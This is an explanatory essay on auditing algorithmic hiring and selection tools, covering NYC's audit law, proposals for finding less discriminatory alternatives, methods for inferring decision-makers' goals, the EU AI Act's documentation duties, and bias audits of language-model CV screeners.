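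An employer that hasn't posted an audit online hasn't necessarily broken the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each company judges for itself whether the law applies. A company with no audit online may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have seen the results and decided not to publish them.

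Employers have a financial reason to choose the last option. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio might help someone bring one. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the audits it examined reported ratios above 0.8.

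The latest official review of enforcement is a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In the same audits, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of those calls never reached DCWP.

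DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations. It now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, but they would still measure only selection and scoring rates.

From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell candidates the purpose of an automated tool and the nature of the decision, but don't have to audit the tool for bias, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An auditor would want both kinds of information, and the purpose would have to be more specific than "to assess applicants".

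### Proposing a goal for the employer to correct

Fagan would let a plaintiff start by guessing the employer's goal. Suppose a call centre's hiring tool picks 100 people, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.70. The rejected applicants guess that the employer wants people who stay, and they build a model that also picks 100. Each group of 100 is expected to include 80 people who stay for a year, but the applicants' model has a ratio of 0.90.

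If the judge found the guess reasonable, the case would survive summary judgment, when a judge can end a lawsuit without a trial. The employer would then have to state its real goals and their weights, and could offer a less discriminatory method of its own.

The guess is useful even if it is wrong. If the call centre replies that turnover counts for 40% and sales for 60%, the plaintiffs now have the objective function and can build a new model for it. If the call centre refuses to correct the guess, it has little basis to object when the court compares the models on turnover.

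An employer that states its goal after seeing the plaintiffs' model can look for something the model does badly and claim that this was its goal all along. A court could reduce this risk by requiring the employer to file its goals before seeing the plaintiffs' results. The court could also check the stated weights against the company's past bonuses and performance reviews. If call-centre managers never got a bonus for sales, a 60% weight on sales would be hard to believe.

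### Who should look for the alternative?

Under Fagan's scheme, plaintiffs still have to find the less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues want to put this duty on the companies that build and use the models, since their work on model multiplicity suggests that such alternatives almost always exist. To defend a disparity in court, a company would have to show that it searched reasonably for an alternative before using the model. Regulators could also require companies to search for alternatives and adopt what they find.

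The idea has some basis in earlier law. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer proving business necessity had to show that there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" with less racial impact. In 1975, the Supreme Court described a third step, in which the plaintiff offers the alternative. The 1978 federal Guidelines still called for employers to make a reasonable search for alternatives when they validated a test.

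Congress then left the matter unclear. In 1989, the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases much harder to win. In 1991, Congress placed the burden of demonstrating an alternative on the plaintiff, but told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that ruling. Black and colleagues argue that courts may therefore still consider alternatives when deciding whether the employer has justified its practice.

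Their practical argument is stronger. Developers already compare many versions of a model, but a rejected applicant usually lacks the data to detect a disparity, let alone the money and expertise to build an alternative model.

Fagan objects that the company would decide when to stop searching, and would have reason to stop early. A court judging whether the search was reasonable would have to work through a complicated technical record. He expects plaintiffs to overcome the cost by suing as a group, hiring lawyers who are paid only if they win, or using an algorithm funded by a philanthropist. He concedes that arbitration agreements and strict rules on what a complaint must contain are obstacles.

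The lending interviews support both sides. Lenders searched because they feared regulators, and few borrowers could have done the search themselves, but most lenders used a method that works poorly on modern models. A court could combine the proposals by requiring companies to search and keep records, and letting plaintiffs test the result with their own model.

Neither proposal removes the need for a goal. Black and colleagues treat an alternative as equally effective if it does as well on the measure the original model was trained to optimise. An employer that trains a model to imitate its managers could therefore search carefully for a less discriminatory way to imitate them without finding out whether the managers choose good workers. Under Fagan's proposal, the plaintiff could at least challenge the measure.

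### Inferring values from an aid programme

An auditor with enough data may be able to work out what an institution values, but this is difficult because each decision reflects both values and beliefs. A programme that gives aid to one family before another may put more weight on that family's welfare, or may expect the aid to help that family more.

In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight separate the two by estimating how much each household benefits. They treat the value of enrolling a household as:

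V = w × (a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ + a₃E₃)

Here E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the estimated effects of the aid on outcomes such as consumption, health and schooling, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the weights on those outcomes, and w is the weight on that kind of household. The researchers look for the weights that best explain the programme's ranking of households.

Suppose aid raises an indigenous household's yearly consumption by 300 dollars and another household's by 200. If raising consumption is the programme's only goal and it ranks both households equally, it implicitly gives a dollar of consumption for the indigenous household two-thirds the weight of a dollar for the other.

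The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families who sent their children to school and health check-ups. The government first introduced it in randomly chosen villages, so the researchers could estimate its effects. PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households. These households also benefited more than others, and the difference was large enough that the ranking implied a lower weight on their welfare. Enrolment rates alone would instead suggest that the programme favoured them.

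The method assumes that the programme's designers knew roughly who would benefit. If they underestimated the effect on indigenous families, the low weight would come from a mistaken forecast rather than indifference. The weights also describe what a programme did, which may differ from what anyone intended or what the law allows. An employer whose past decisions gave women's output a weight of 0.8 could not defend that weight as a legitimate goal, though a plaintiff might use it as evidence of discrimination.

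### The danger of judging people on one aim

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges in New York City with an algorithm. When judges decided whether to release a defendant before trial, state law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained the algorithm on cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict this risk.

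"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that using its algorithm to decide which defendants to release before trial would cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

The judges may also have cared about things other than missed court dates, so this evidence that they made mistakes may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a judge can jail only one of two defendants. The first has a 30% chance of missing court and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime. The second has a 10% chance of missing court and a 15% chance of committing a violent crime. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would jail the first. But if a violent crime is ten times as bad as a missed court date, the expected harm, measured in missed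 court dates, is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 from releasing the first defendant and 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60 from releasing the second, so the judge is right to jail the second.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues call this error omitted-payoff bias. An auditor would make the same error by calling an employer's choices irrational because they did not minimise turnover, when the employer also wanted sales.

The researchers checked several other aims the judges might have had. The algorithm could also reduce arrests for violent crimes, and it kept most of its gain, about 23%, when required to release every racial group at the same rate. These checks make the judges' other aims a less likely explanation for the gain, but they can't cover aims for which there is no data, such as letting a defendant keep a job or care for a child.

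### Testing for mistakes without knowing the goal exactly

Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) offers a test that requires less knowledge of a judge's aims. It checks whether any consistent level of acceptable risk could explain the judge's decisions.

Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and two judges each see 100 defendants who have never missed a court date. The lenient judge releases 95 of them, and 12 miss court. Even if the five he jailed would all have missed it too, the total would be 17. The strict judge releases 60 of her 100, and five miss court. Because assignment was random, her defendants should be much like his, so, ignoring sampling error, at most 17 of them would miss court if all were released. Five of those 17 are among the people she released, which leaves at most 12 of the 40 she jailed, or 30%.

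The strict judge also releases 50 people who have missed court before, and 20 of them (40%) miss it again. If she released only people whose risk was below some limit, that limit must have been at least 40%. Everyone she jailed should then have had a risk of at least 40%, but their average was no more than 30%. No single limit fits both sets of decisions, so she must have misjudged someone's risk.

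Rambachan applied a test of this kind to the New York City data and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He didn't have to know how much risk each judge would accept, and he could let that limit vary with characteristics such as the defendant's race and age.

He did have to assume that some characteristics mattered only because of what they predicted. If the strict judge jailed first-time defendants partly to frighten them into behaving better, she may have had a lower limit for them, which would remove the contradiction. A test like this can show that a decision-maker's choices are inconsistent with every goal in a set, but someone still has to decide which goals to include.

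### Writing a formula to fit the choices

An institution that knows what auditors look for can invent a respectable method after making its decisions. Fagan imagines a university that chooses its students in secret, then searches its data for a harmless-looking formula that would have chosen the same people. The formula might use the first letter of an applicant's surname, or combine volunteering at a food bank with the grade in one class.

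With enough variables, it is easy to write a formula afterwards that reproduces the decisions. A formula with 50 weighted variables has 51 numbers to adjust, including the cut-off. The mathematician Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that such a formula can reproduce any set of decisions about 51 applicants, and half of all possible sets of decisions about 102, unless the applicants' data line up in unusual ways. The formula could therefore fit the university's decisions even if the university chose applicants by race, by favouritism or at random.

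Writing a formula afterwards to fit the admissions decisions doesn't change who got in, so the gap in selection rates stays the same. It mainly defeats audits that look for suspicious inputs. Under Fagan's test, a plaintiff would have to find a formula with even less proxy power than the university's, which the university had designed to have very little.

A goal written after the decision does more damage to an audit than an unstated one. If the university chooses a class and then declares that it wants students with exactly that mix of traits, no other class can serve the goal as well, so every less discriminatory alternative fails, however large the disparity.

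An auditor can test a suspicious formula on new applicants. A formula that the university actually uses should predict next year's decisions too. One built to fit last year's class will probably do much worse, because the surname letters that happened to fit one set of applicants won't fit the next.

### Committing in advance

Fagan proposes that a university announce its selection algorithm before making decisions, or commit to the same one for several years. This would stop the university from fitting the formula to a class it had already chosen. Small experiments suggest that committing to criteria in advance may also reduce bias in human decisions.

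If the university publishes the formula, applicants will adapt to it, perhaps by volunteering at food banks. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, suggests using cryptographic commitments to avoid this. The university would publish a short code calculated from its formula. Nobody could work out the formula from the code, but if the university later revealed a different formula to an auditor, the code would not match.

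A commitment prevents the university from changing its formula later, but doesn't make the formula fair. The university could test hundreds of formulas on last year's applicants and commit to the one that admits the mix of students it wants, since this year's applicants will probably be similar. So it should also commit to a goal and to the outcome it will use to check whether the formula achieves it.

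### Limiting the number of variables

If two algorithms achieve the same goal with the same proxy power, Fagan would prefer the one with fewer variables. This preference makes sense because fewer variables make retrofitting harder. With five variables instead of 50, a weighted formula could reproduce fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible sets of decisions about 102 applicants.

The limit would be easy to evade. A university could merge 20 variables into one "readiness index" and count it as a single variable. A single variable can also cause all the harm, as a postcode does in a segregated city. And when many weak signals together predict an outcome well, as the digital traces did in the German shop, a strict limit could make the model less accurate for everyone. The number of variables is therefore a reasonable tie-breaker, but a poor substitute for testing the formula on new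 cases.

### Challenging a committee whose reasoning is hidden

Fagan's contests between models on locked test data also work against decision-makers who have no formula, because the plaintiff needs to compare only the results. In his example, a committee votes on promoting 300 middle managers, of whom 275 are under 40 and 25 are older. It promotes none of the older ones, and the company says it only wanted to maximise profit. If a plaintiff's algorithm picks managers with the same projected profit and a better balance of ages, Fagan would count it as a less discriminatory alternative, whatever the committee discussed.

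The comparison fits claims about race or sex better than claims about age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer accused of disparate impact by age can rely on a reasonable factor other than age, without showing that less discriminatory methods would have failed.

The larger problem is projecting profit, because nobody knows how much the managers whom the committee passed over would have earned for the company as senior managers. If the company projects profit from past promotions and the plaintiff from sales records, each side may win by its own measure. Fagan suggests the parties could use an industry consensus instead, but many jobs have none.

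Synthetic locked data raise a similar difficulty, because whoever invents the candidates must also decide how well each would have done, and that choice could determine who wins the contest. The company may also have years of applications to train on, while the plaintiff has only public datasets.

These contests are most convincing when the outcome is known for everyone in the test. For example, a tax office could run both models on a random sample of returns it has fully audited and compare how much unpaid tax each one finds.

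### The European duty to write down the goal

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into use. High-risk systems include those used to recruit workers, assess people's creditworthiness and decide who gets into a university. Under Annex IV of the Act, the documentation must include "what the system is designed to optimise for", the main design choices and assumptions, the relevance of the different parameters, and how the developer tested for potentially discriminatory effects.

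These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit tools, as the National Law Review reported that month.

The documentation duty would make it harder to retrofit a goal. If a lawsuit or inspection comes three years later, an authority can compare the company's explanation with a document the company wrote beforehand. Developers have to keep the documentation up to date and store it for ten years.

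The Act also has gaps. Authorities can demand the documentation, but the Act doesn't require the developer to publish it, so a rejected applicant or an independent auditor may never see it. The developer usually writes the documentation, while the employer that uses the tool may have a different goal. A developer might report only that its system minimises prediction error on past hiring decisions. That would accurately describe the training loss and the target outcome, but it wouldn't explain why anyone should want to repeat those decisions. And the Act doesn't require the developer to look for another system that does the job with less disparity.

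### Language models that were never trained to pick workers

An employer that ranks applicants with a general-purpose language model may never have decided what makes a good employee. Developers train such models to predict text, then adjust them using ratings of their answers and other feedback, so an off-the-shelf model has no target outcome related to the job.

Under the AI Act, a company that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the developer's duties, including the documentation duty. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV screener may therefore have to write down what the screener is designed to optimise for.

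When there is no outcome to predict, researchers have mostly measured whether irrelevant details change a model's answer. Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

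Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details to the prompt, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. Models that had shown little bias in simpler tests then favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. The results of such a test therefore apply only to a particular model and prompt, and many employers have since moved to newer models.

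Other audits in 2025 tested details unrelated to race or sex. David Rozado gave pairs of equally qualified candidates to 22 models, which chose the candidate listed first about 64% of the time. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that models tend to choose CVs they wrote themselves. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own.

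These findings are useful because an auditor can interpret them without knowing the employer's goal. No plausible goal could justify choosing whoever comes first in the file. But a model could pass all of these tests and still rank people by something unrelated to the work.

Selection rates can also hide problems when one tool screens for several jobs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study which found that AI hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. A simple example shows how this can happen:

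| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Management jobs | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.33 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

An audit that pools the jobs finds no disparity, although the tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job and steers Group B away from management.

People who review a model's suggestions may not correct them. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

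An employer with good records could run a more informative audit by giving the model the original applications of several hundred past hires, with the names removed, and checking whether its scores predict who stayed or performed well in each group. The test would leave out everyone the employer rejected, which is the selective labels problem again. But the employer could rewrite the prompt, for instance to ask who is likely to stay for a year, and rerun the same applications at little cost. Each prompt is in effect a new model, so an auditor could compare dozens in an afternoon and look for one that predicts the outcome equally well with a smaller gap between groups.
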